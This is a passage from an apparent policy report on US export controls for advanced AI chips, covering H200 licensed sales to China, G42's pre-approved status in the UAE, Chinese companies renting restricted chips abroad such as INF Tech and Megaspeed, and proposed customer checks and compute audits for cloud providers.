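BIS says in the rule that it will "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications by any method it considers appropriate. But none of the certifications commits the recipient to letting US officials into the building. BIS can attach further conditions to a license and may have done so for some buyers, but it doesn't publish individual licenses.

A visit also needs the Chinese commerce ministry's cooperation, which was mostly lacking in the late 1990s. In October 2022 BIS introduced penalties for delayed visits, and these penalties seem to have helped for a time. In August 2023 BIS removed 27 Chinese organizations from the Unverified List after checks established that they were genuine. So inspections in China are possible when the Chinese government sees an advantage in allowing them.

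For the H200, BIS can also apply pressure by refusing the next license. That would worry ByteDance or Tencent, which want the chips, much more than the Chinese government, which has been keeping most of them out. Putting Tencent on the Unverified List would be a stronger threat, but also a major diplomatic step that the White House might not want to take over one delayed visit.

If inspectors get in, they can count the H200s, compare serial numbers and authenticate some of the chips. This would show that the buyer had not sold them to an undeclared owner. To learn what the chips are used for, inspectors would have to see customer records and usage logs. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organizations from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement agencies without official approval, so a company could have a legal reason to refuse to share these records even if it had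 nothing to hide.

BIS would therefore have a reasonable chance of confirming where licensed chips are in China if both governments wanted it to. To confirm that the chips are being put to civilian use, it would need access that neither the rule nor past practice provides.

### What reached China in 2026

Very few chips arrived in the first half of the year, so the conditions were mostly theoretical. *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes Jeffrey Kessler, head of BIS, telling Congress on July 14 that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far". *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that this included Hong Kong, which US export rules treat as part of China.

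Licensing was not the main obstacle, as BIS had by then approved a broader group of buyers, according to Li (2026) in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). If that is right, it is worrying, because case-by-case review is supposed to replace a general ban, and officials under pressure to approve have less time to question what a buyer says about itself.

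China had been blocking H200 imports, but in August it began to admit some under its own case-by-case licenses (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Within a few weeks, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), and a few other Chinese companies expected similar deliveries.

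These were small amounts compared with what BIS had allowed. According to James, the US licensed up to 100,000 chips per company, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that those chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run them. A large stock of unusable chips would be an obvious candidate for an early inspection, given what allegedly happened in Company-1's warehouse.

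Deliveries then grew. In its third quarter, which ended in late October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed products from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Colette Kress, then the interim chief executive, giving this figure. At the average price in Hsu's orders, about $23,000, that would be roughly 100,000 chips, or fewer if Nvidia charged more. A single quarter of licensed sales may have brought China about as many chips as all the smuggling alleged in the four cases counted earlier. The sales made up about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data center revenue Nvidia reported for the quarter.

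On November 17, Kress announced that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China. The company's forecast of $130 billion in revenue for the following quarter excludes China, as Wraight (2026) reports in *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*. BIS had not withdrawn the January rule, so this was Nvidia's decision. The announcement came about a week after Jensen Huang stepped down as chief executive and a day after BIS issued its new restrictions on foreign data centers with Chinese customers.

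The halt may not last. According to *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him* (Occhino, 2026), Nvidia's board brought Huang back on November 23. He had negotiated the H200 arrangement with Trump, and by early December he was again defending licensed sales to China.

### The argument for selling

Huang mainly argues that if American companies can't sell in China, Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, will have a protected market in which to grow. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that he also sees licensed sales as a way to preserve American influence. In April he had called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News. Kessler made a related argument for BIS, saying that adjusting the controls as technology changes would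 strengthen the "American technology ecosystem", according to Descartes.

In 2026 China turned away most of the H200s that the United States offered, which weakens the argument about Huawei. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. If he is right, Huawei gets a protected market whatever Washington does. Huang could plausibly answer that years of American restrictions taught Beijing not to depend on Nvidia, but selling H200s now would not necessarily undo that.

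Another argument is that refusing to sell does little to stop the most dangerous uses. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that developing weapons of mass destruction may not take exceptional computing power, so a determined government could do it with domestic or smuggled chips. If so, a false promise of civilian use harms the United States less than it seems.

This argument is stronger for small military projects than for the most advanced AI models, which take far more chips to develop and which the army could use later. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, opposes selling China either powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so he, like Huang, has a commercial interest in whether the sales go ahead. But refusing to sell has a practical advantage, because nobody then has to find out what a Chinese company does with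 chips it bought legally.

When a sale is licensed rather than smuggled, BIS knows the buyer, the chip model and the quantity, and it has a named company to question if something goes wrong. If Chinese technology companies could get enough chips this way, they would have less reason to pay smugglers. But a military laboratory could not get a license under its own name, so it would still need a smuggler or a friendly cloud company.

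## Pre-approved data centers in the Gulf

Each sale of H200s to China needs its own application. For data centers in friendlier countries, BIS has tried vetting the operator and site once, then allowing chip shipments without individual licenses and monitoring the chips afterward. It created a general program for this in October 2024. In July 2026 it gave a similar privilege to the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 and other named organizations in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), but that rule requires much less monitoring.

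### The Data Center Validated End User program

A validated end user is a foreign company to which exporters can ship certain controlled goods without applying for a license each time. Before the 2024 rule, the status existed for companies in China and India, including the Chinese factories of Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers*. The rule opened it to data centers in any country where advanced chips need a license, except countries under a US arms embargo.

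The Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) requires the operator, in order to qualify, to give BIS a list of its current and potential customers, unless a law or some other exceptional circumstance prevents this. The operator must also describe any dealings with organizations on US restricted-party lists and explain who can enter the building and who can log in to the systems. Finally, it must submit a technology control plan stating how much computing power each end use requires, so officials can compare that figure with later use.

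The operator's government must assure the United States that the technology will be safe and secure. This could prevent some of the trouble BIS had in the late 1990s, when it tried to arrange visits to computers already in China. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State then decides whether to grant approval. It can attach conditions, such as a limit on the computing power the operator provides to "entities or countries of concern".

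Before the first shipment, the exporter still collects a signed certification of the end use. After that the operator reports to BIS every six months on:

- the chips it has in stock, when they arrived and who received them
- how it is using its computing power
- who its current customers are and what they use the computing power for.

BIS can inspect the records and the site. The operator may not pass chips to another company in the same country, and it must promptly report any material change to the information in its application. BIS can revise, suspend or revoke the operator's status.

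These reports cover where the chips are, who uses them and for what, which is more than BIS gets from an ordinary sale. The inventory is the easiest part to check, because an inspector can compare it with the exporters' records and with the chips in the building. The descriptions of customers and their work are still the operator's own declarations. Reporting twice a year makes a lie somewhat harder to maintain, because officials can compare each report with the last one and with the technology control plan. But an operator could still describe military work as commercial in every report.

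Losing pre-approved status stops future shipments but doesn't remove the chips already in the data center. The conditions attached to those chips can lapse if BIS later stops requiring a license for that kind of chip in that country. The operator then only has to follow the ordinary export rules, although BIS can still review the operator's old records.

### The worldwide version

BIS expected only about ten applications for the 2024 program. The *AI Diffusion Rule*, which BIS issued in January 2025, would have made advance approval a normal way to buy AI chips in large quantities. Companies from a short list of close allies could have bought chips for use in those countries without a license after signing a one-time certification. Most other buyers outside the arms-embargoed countries could have bought up to 26.9 million units of total processing performance a year without a license, equivalent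 to about 1,700 H200s. For larger amounts, they would have needed a license or validated status. Exporters were due to comply with most of the rule from May 15, 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, but BIS announced on May 13 that it would not enforce it. BIS sent a planned replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The formal repeal that November kept a few provisions, including one that extends US controls to chips made abroad with American technology, whatever their destination, according to Morrison Foerster. Meanwhile, the United States has negotiated separate arrangements with individual governments.

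### G42, Humain and the first licenses

G42 develops AI models and runs data centers. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chair of a House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42, alleging it had links to Chinese military companies. G42 denied this, and a month later it said it had sold its investments in China. In April Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. The Biden administration supported the partnership, according to CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft*, while tightening the chip controls.

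G42 sold its shares in Chinese companies, but that left open whether it might rent computing power to them. Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that G42's later license applications were contentious inside the US government, partly for that reason. In October 2025 the United States approved shipments to the UAE for American companies such as Oracle while G42's applications were still stuck, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. Since the country was the same, the hesitation was evidently about the operator.

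In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, on condition that it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", Times of AI reported. Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi government, received a similar approval. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, called 35,000 chips modest, because a one-gigawatt data center needs roughly 500,000. G42 is helping to build a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. At that rate the full campus could use about 2.5 million chips, so the first license covered less than 2 percent of them.

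### Chips without licenses in the UAE

Eight months later, BIS stopped requiring licenses for G42's chips. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out the rule, which took effect on July 10. It lets UAE government agencies, G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 receive advanced chips without a license. It does the same for eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Other buyers in the UAE still need to get a license or be added to the list. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) calls this an "entity-specific approval framework".

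The list resembles the 2024 program in that BIS names a trusted recipient in advance. The published requirements differ considerably.

| | Data Center Validated End User program, 2024 | UAE list, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides on applicants | Commerce, Defense, Energy and State | The commerce secretary, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser |
| Customer list | Required with the application and every six months | Not mentioned |
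| Reports on inventory and use | Every six months | Not mentioned |
| On-site reviews | The operator must allow them | Not mentioned |
| End of the status | BIS can suspend or revoke it | Automatic for G42 and Core42 on April 6, 2027, unless BIS decides otherwise |

G42 may have accepted stricter terms elsewhere. BIS writes that the list is consistent with an AI agreement the US and the UAE reached in May 2025, and refers to UAE commitments to protect American technology. BIS also has an export control officer stationed in the UAE. But the rule doesn't specify whether the conditions on G42's 2025 license still apply to the chips it bought under that license, or whether similar conditions apply to new ones. Outsiders therefore can't tell which reports, if any, G42 now owes BIS.

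The 2027 expiry date is the clearest check in the rule. To keep their status, G42 and Core42 must either become "U.S. companies" by then or apply to BIS. The rule does not define "U.S. companies". If G42 moved its headquarters to the United States, more of its executives and records might come under the jurisdiction of American courts, but the move wouldn't change who uses the chips.

Unlike G42, Humain still needs licenses, because Saudi Arabia remains outside the group of countries that the UAE joined in July. If officials came to doubt Humain, they could hold up its next application while they asked questions. To stop a shipment to G42 before April 2027, they would have to change the list or invoke an end-use or end-user control, for example by sending exporters an "is informed" letter. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that there would no longer be room for debate within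 the administration. That debate was slow, but it gave several agencies a chance to object.

### What G42 has promised to show

G42's main security commitment is the Regulated Technology Environment, a set of rules and controls for running American chips. G42 says it developed them under the guidance of the US and UAE governments. The controls include screening staff, restricting access to the building and the systems, logging activity and keeping the regulated chips separate from other equipment. Some of them follow a published US cybersecurity standard, NIST SP 800-53, so an auditor could test them against it.

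After the UAE joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains, G42 announced plans for another "assurance framework". It would verify where the chips are and who physically controls them, and continuously report on their authorized use. G42 calls the result a "Common Operating Picture". Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, said the approach could be "unprecedented", according to The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*.

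The announcement mostly describes intentions. G42 "intends to deploy" cryptographic tracking of how its clusters use computing power, down to individual tokens. The announcement doesn't define tokens, but they are usually the short pieces of text that a language model processes. A tamper-proof count of tokens would show how much a model had been used. To show who had used it, G42 would also have to link the count to a customer account, and someone would have to check who was behind the account. Neither step would establish what the customer wanted the text for.

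G42 also names no outside body that would verify any of this. It promises "structured engagement channels" with regulators, which could mean anything from a live data feed to a meeting twice a year. A company that controls both the sensors and the reports to regulators can leave things out of those reports. If BIS received the underlying records directly, G42 would have to falsify the measurements to hide a breach.

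The public can read the July rule and G42's description of its own controls, but not G42's license. US law generally keeps the information that companies give BIS for licensing confidential. There are good reasons to keep a data center's floor plan and security arrangements secret, but it would be much less risky to publish how many inspections officials had carried out, how many chips they had tested and how many they couldn't find. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether a site is well monitored or has never been visited.

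### What would reveal a breach

If someone took 1,000 chips out of one of these data centers and sold them to China, inspectors could find out by checking randomly chosen serial numbers, but a larger site would require more checks. If G42 had 35,000 chips, about 100 random checks would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. With 500,000 chips, the same chance would require about 1,500 checks. A large site therefore needs a complete electronic inventory as well as occasional visits, so that inspectors can detect missing chips even if they don't happen to pick the right serial numbers.

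Thieves would also have to get the servers past guards, cameras and the staff who keep the machines running. Renting the chips to a front company without moving them would be simpler. Inspectors would still find every chip in place, and evidence of the breach would appear only in contracts, payments and usage logs. Under the 2024 program, BIS could compare those records with the customer list it receives every six months. For G42, BIS would depend on whatever access the unpublished terms provide.

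The July list doesn't override the end-use controls, so G42 is also subject to the November 2026 rule on data centers that serve Chinese companies. The rule's threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200s. A GB300 is considerably faster than an H200, so the threshold is less than 2 percent of G42's first allotment. A Chinese customer could exceed that threshold without visibly changing the data center's electricity use.

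Insiders might be the most likely source of information about misuse. The drug investigation in Taiwan and the anonymous email in the Thai case suggest that enforcement depends heavily on luck and informants. G42's employees would know more than any visiting official, but reporting a company whose chairman is the national security adviser could be dangerous for someone living in the UAE. American companies working at the same site might also notice misuse, but they would have a commercial reason to keep quiet if a scandal could interrupt their own supply of chips.

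### How much leverage lasts

The strongest argument for approving sites in advance is that BIS could focus on a few huge data centers instead of following servers through many small resellers. It could station people there permanently, learn how the sites operate and return whenever something looks odd. The operator also can't easily disappear. G42 has a campus, a partnership with Microsoft and plans that depend on buying American chips for years, whereas a smuggler can replace a shell company like Hao Global with another.

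G42's owners currently have a strong reason to police their own staff and customers. If the company's campus eventually holds 2.5 million chips, nearly all of them have yet to arrive, and one proven diversion could cost G42 far more than it would earn from selling a few thousand chips to China. A promise of more chips later is probably a better deterrent than a fine, especially for a company backed by a very rich government.

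The deterrent weakens as the chips arrive, because BIS can withhold future shipments but can't take back chips already delivered. After several years of deliveries, the UAE could run large AI models on what it already has. BIS would keep some leverage, since chips fail and newer chips soon make old ones uncompetitive, but a threat to withhold upgrades is weaker than a threat to leave a data center empty. Delivering the chips in stages, with an inspection before each stage, would preserve more of the leverage. As written, the July rule gives up this approach until April 2027.

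The United States might also hesitate to carry out its threat. American companies plan to use the Abu Dhabi campus, so cutting it off would hurt them too. BIS justified the July rule partly by the UAE's help against Iran and its investments in the United States, which BIS valued at more than $1 trillion. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company tied to the Trump family. The rule also promised favorable review of chip exports involving MGX, a UAE state-backed investment firm. MGX had used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). These ties don't prove that officials would overlook a breach, but they make it harder to rely on officials' private assurances and strengthen the case for an auditor whom neither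 government can easily overrule.

Even if G42 is approved, its customers also need to be checked. BIS can investigate one operator thoroughly, but that operator may rent chips to hundreds of companies, each with its own owners and subsidiaries. G42 could keep every chip in Abu Dhabi, report honestly and still rent computing power to a Dubai firm secretly owned by a Chinese company.

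## Chinese companies renting restricted chips abroad

Chinese companies can sometimes use restricted chips openly by renting them abroad. In 2025 INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health care, rented about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Jakarta under its own name. US rules would have barred it from buying those chips for use in China. The Indonesian company that owned the chips apparently kept them where it had said it would, and lawyers considered the arrangement legal.

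US export controls have mainly restricted who can possess a chip, and a renter never possesses one. The renter sends data and instructions over a network and downloads the result, which may be a finished AI model. A cloud company can therefore truthfully name itself as the end user while a Chinese customer decides what the chips compute. BIS began to restrict such rentals in November 2026, but only above a certain amount of computing power.

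### How INF Tech got its chips

The Wall Street Journal traced the deal in November 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's summary, *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a Californian company that builds AI servers. Aivres sold 32 server racks to the telecommunications company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. Each rack held 72 chips, for a total of 2,304 at roughly $43,000 each. Aivres had reportedly found Indosat a customer, INF Tech, and Indosat bought the racks only after it had a contract. The servers were in Jakarta by October 2025.

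No step in this chain seems to have needed a license at the time:

| Step | Control that might have applied | Why it apparently did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia sells the chips to Aivres | Export license | Both companies are in the United States |
| Aivres sells the racks to Indosat | Destination, headquarters and Entity List controls | Indonesia was not yet a restricted destination, and Indosat was neither a Chinese company nor on the Entity List |
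| Indosat rents the chips to INF Tech | Headquarters control | BIS did not treat remote use as an export |
| INF Tech uses the chips | Controls on weapons and military-intelligence uses | INF Tech says it does no military research |

Aivres's link to Inspur might also have led a cautious seller to ask more questions. Inspur is a Chinese server maker that the United States put on the Entity List in 2023 over alleged work on military supercomputers. It owns a third of Aivres's parent company, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*. That share is below the 50 percent threshold in BIS's suspended affiliates rule. Federal investigators have since taken an interest in Aivres, according to a summary of press reports in OECD's *Chinese Tech Giant Circumvents U.S. AI Chip Export Controls via U.S. Subsidiary* (2026).

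INF Tech also has ties to Fudan University in Shanghai. The company's founder, Qi Yuan, an American citizen, heads the university's AI institute, and university representatives reportedly took part in the negotiations with Indosat. Only INF Tech signed the contract, so it would not necessarily show whether university researchers also used the chips.

Nvidia told the Journal that its compliance team had cleared its partners before they received the chips. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said American and Chinese customers go through the same checks: "If it clears all the regulations, we support it." Both accounts may well be true, and an inspector in Jakarta would probably have found every chip in place.

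Some Chinese companies have rented chips on a much larger scale. TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (March 2026) described ByteDance's plan to use a large Blackwell cluster belonging to Aolani, a Malaysian cloud company. Alibaba trained models in Southeast Asian data centers, according to Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025).

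The US government says Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. Before November 2026, buying the chips would have required a license almost anywhere outside the United States, but renting them generally would not.

The renter's staff can also travel to the data center. In March 2025, Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data to build models on Nvidia chips there. The Malaysian government said it was verifying the report, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

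### Why renting a chip is not exporting it

The EAR apply to goods, software and technology. Computing time is a service, and BIS concluded in 2009 that a company selling it does not export its computer, because a customer who only uses the computer receives none of the three. A customer who also downloads controlled software may still be receiving an export.

BIS kept this reasoning in November 2026. The new data center control applies to the hardware, above the threshold of 12 million units of total processing performance, and BIS still doesn't require a license for the rental itself.

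Each Blackwell chip of the type in Indosat's racks scores about 40,000, so about 300 of them reach the threshold. INF Tech's 2,304 chips have a total score of about 92 million, nearly eight times the threshold. If Indosat placed the same order today, the exporter would need a license both because of the customer and because Indonesia is now a restricted destination. It is less clear how the rule affects the chips already in Jakarta, because BIS controls exports, re-exports and transfers, and continuing an existing rental might not count as any of these.

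The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a BIS license for the deal, because the order was more than three times the rule's yearly license-free allowance. Tom's Hardware goes further, writing that the rule would have prevented the deal.

Rentals below the new threshold may still require a license. In a policy statement of May 13, 2025, BIS warned that a license may be needed when someone knows that an AI model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, and the model is being trained for a company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. This can apply to an exporter who sells chips to a foreign cloud company for such training, and to a cloud company that starts using chips it already owns for that purpose. Avellar and Grunewald point out that it can also apply to Americans who provide training services, even if they never sell or move a chip.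 An American engineer employed by an Indonesian data center could need a license to help with such a training run.

But a prosecutor would have to show that the person knew about the weapons or intelligence purpose. A cloud company that never asks what its customers are training is unlikely to know, although deliberately avoiding the facts can count against it. The statement would not have stopped INF Tech from training a finance model.

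### Customer identification and the bills in Congress

The US government had tried earlier to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers. In January 2024 BIS proposed a rule based on executive orders signed by Trump in January 2021 and Biden in October 2023. The rule would have required American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and IP addresses, and to find out who ultimately owned it. They would also have had to make their foreign resellers do the same, and to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be useful for cyberattacks.

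BIS took comments on the proposed rule until the end of April 2024 but did not issue a final version before Biden left office. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training. The identity checks were based on Trump's own 2021 order, which did not depend on Biden's.

Even if the rule had been finalized, it probably would not have covered INF Tech's rental. It would have applied to American cloud companies and their foreign resellers, whereas Indosat is an Indonesian company that bought its own servers. The rule would also have required providers to identify Chinese customers but not to turn them away.

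The Remote Access Security Act would address the legal gap more directly by giving BIS the power to regulate remote access to controlled items when national security or foreign policy is at risk. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, and Avellar and Grunewald describe it as still under consideration in Congress that July. In late November, ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) named three other export control bills on course to become part of the year-end defense legislation, but did not mention this one.

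A narrower bill, the Cloud Security Act, appeared in June 2026. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report to the Commerce Department suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Its voluntary approach suggests that nothing like the mandatory reports proposed in 2024 was in force by then.

The November rule makes new legislation less urgent but not redundant. BIS can now restrict rentals when it controls the supply of chips, and it can attach conditions about cloud customers to licenses. The act would give it a clearer way to deal with chips already in data centers. Congress might also want a firmer basis for the restrictions, because the November rule is an interim one and the Commerce Department says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data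 centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

### Megaspeed

The investigation of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company at the center of Nvidia's troubles in Congress, is more serious than the questions about INF Tech. US officials want to know whether Megaspeed smuggled chips into China and who really owns it, because smuggling or the owner's identity could make otherwise ordinary purchases illegal.

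Megaspeed began as the foreign business of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with ties to state-backed investors. 7Road split it off in 2023, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. Megaspeed listed Alice Huang as managing director in its corporate records for only its first eight months, although she also described herself as its chief executive. A later director came from Singapore but lived in Shanghai.

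This history matters because, under the headquarters control, shipments of advanced chips to Megaspeed would have needed a license since November 2023 if its ultimate parent were in China. If Megaspeed was independent, it could have bought chips for Singapore or Malaysia without a license and, until November 2026, generally rented them to Chinese customers.

The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025 its agents and Singaporean police visited the company and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. On November 23, 2026, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), which quotes the rule, notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that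 any had happened. Bot Mutiny found no reports of criminal charges against the company.

| Question | What is known | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Are the chips where Megaspeed says? | Officials visited in June 2025 | Whether any chips reached China |
| Who controls Megaspeed? | It came out of a Chinese company, which is not in itself illegal | Whether its ultimate parent is in China |
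| Did its customers use the chips for a prohibited purpose? | Renting to Chinese companies was generally lawful before November 2026 | What those customers computed |

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips and verify its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). An accurate census would be good evidence of whether chips were smuggled, particularly if the lawyers verified the chips' identities cryptographically and let BIS choose some to check. It would not establish who owns the company or who used the chips.

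Singapore is investigating whether Megaspeed broke Singaporean law. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said police had earlier questioned Alice Huang and released her because there was "no basis for further prosecution", according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Breaking US export rules is not automatically a crime in Singapore, so her release does not show that she complied with them.

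The list also includes Apex Enterprise Solutions, which press reports identify as an Alibaba subsidiary. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will use all legal means to protect its rights.

BIS will normally refuse licenses for exports to the listed companies. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the listing covers chips made abroad, because BIS left out a footnote it often uses to cover them. BIS replied that its existing rules cover those chips. The listing came more than a year after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and it does not remove the chips Megaspeed already has.

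### Checking a cloud customer

A know-your-customer check on someone who rents chips resembles the check on a buyer. Suppose an invented Singapore company, Harbor Analytics, asks an Indonesian cloud company for 1,000 chips. Avellar and Grunewald designed their enhanced check for chip exporters, but a cloud company could follow nearly the same steps:

1. Harbor supplies its legal name, registration number and address, its shareholders and their stakes, the names of its directors, and a description of what it plans to compute. It also signs a statement that the work is not for the military or for weapons of mass destruction.
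2. The cloud company looks up Harbor's registration and traces its owners until it reaches the ultimate parent. For a large customer it can pay for software that searches corporate filings in many countries.
3. It compares every name with the Entity List, the Treasury's sanctions lists and the other US restricted-party lists.
4. It checks whether Harbor's business plausibly needs 1,000 chips and asks about anything suspicious, such as a very recent founding date.
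5. If the answers are satisfactory, it records them, signs an attestation that it has done the check, and opens the account.

INF Tech would probably have passed such a check in 2025. Indosat knew its customer was Chinese, and the law allowed it to serve Chinese customers. The check has become more important since November 2026, because the customer's nationality can now determine whether a data center's chips need a license. That also gives Chinese customers a stronger reason to hide their nationality.

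A Chinese company's subsidiary can pass the check if the cloud company stops tracing ownership before it reaches the parent. Harbor's register entry may name only a Singaporean holding company, which is owned by a foreign fund that does not publish its investors. Search software will miss the Chinese parent if its data are incomplete or out of date. The US government has been examining Megaspeed's ownership for more than a year, with powers that no cloud company has, so a compliance officer with a week to approve a customer may not be able to identify who owns a similarly structured company.

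If Harbor is instead an honest local company that resells computing power, all its answers in the check can be correct, but the cloud company still learns nothing about the people who use its chips. It could require Harbor to check its own customers and pass on their names. Harbor may resist, because the cloud company could then offer those customers a lower price directly.

If a cloud company screens only names, a customer it has turned away can return by registering a new company, which will not be on any screening list. A customer may also split an order across several names so that no single order is large enough to trigger the full check. A careful provider would check whether accounts share directors, payment details or login addresses, and would limit new customers' capacity at first.

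Avellar and Grunewald also propose that accredited auditors review whether companies do these checks. For chip sales, BIS could compare the completed checks with shipping records to find large customers that an exporter had not reported. A rental leaves no shipping record, so to find a cloud customer that a provider had not reported, BIS would need to know how much computing power the provider supplied and to whom.

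### Measuring what each customer receives

An audit of computing power adds up what a cloud company has supplied to each customer over a period. The company starts with its records of which chips it assigned to whom, then calculates:

computing power supplied = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that the customer actually achieves. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so it is well below 100 percent in practice. Applied to a cluster the size of INF Tech's, with an assumed utilization of 40 percent, the calculation for 90 days is:

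| Quantity | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Chips | 2,304 |
| Peak speed per chip, for 16-bit numbers | 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second |
| Utilization | 0.4 |
| Time | 7,776,000 seconds |
| Total | about 1.8 × 10^25 operations |

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This cluster of 2,304 chips, though small by the standards of the largest AI companies, could perform that many operations in about 50 days.

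The result is an estimate that depends on the assumed utilization and number format. The total would be 1.3 × 10^25 at 30 percent utilization and 2.2 × 10^25 at 50 percent. Using 8-bit numbers would double the peak speed. Auditors would have to prescribe the same assumptions for every provider, or two companies supplying identical service could report very different totals.

If a provider cannot measure utilization, Avellar and Grunewald suggest estimating it from power use or applying a standard figure to the hours billed. An auditor can also use billing records to check the total. The cluster in the example would produce about 5 million chip-hours in 90 days. If a provider has enough chips for 20 million chip-hours but reports customers for only 12 million, the auditor can ask whether chips were idle for the other 8 million. A high electricity bill would be evidence that they were running.

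Under the proposal, providers would report twice a year on customers above a certain size. The method's medium grade seems fair if auditors see the original logs, but it is probably too high if they see only the provider's summary. Auditors would need other measurements to tell whether the chips were training a model.

### Splitting the work among providers

A customer can stay below any reporting limit by renting from several companies. Suppose providers must report anyone who receives more than 10^25 operations in six months. If a customer gets half that amount from each of four providers, it receives 2 × 10^25 in total, but no provider has to report it.

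The November rule may have the same weakness, because it counts separate data centers together only if they are linked. Ten unrelated operators could each rent 250 Blackwell chips to the same Chinese company. Each would supply 10 million units, which is below the threshold of 12 million, but the company would have 100 million in total. Operators in Malaysia or Indonesia would normally need a license anyway, but those in many other countries would not.

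Chips training one large model must exchange data constantly, which works much better in one building than across ten. But a company can easily split up work that doesn't need a single large cluster, such as testing many small models, generating training data or running a finished model for its users.

Avellar and Grunewald therefore think providers would need a shared platform. Each provider would submit the customer's identity and total, and the platform would add up each customer's totals across providers. They compare this to the financial sector, where US law lets banks share information about suspected money laundering. A transfer that looks normal to one bank may look suspicious next to transfers at other banks.

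This works only if the platform recognizes the customer. If the customer uses a different subsidiary with each provider, the platform will not add the totals together unless somebody has identified the common parent. Foreign providers would also have to take part. An American law can require Amazon or Microsoft to do so, but BIS would probably have to make participation a condition of supplying chips to an Indonesian company.

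### Cost, competition and privacy

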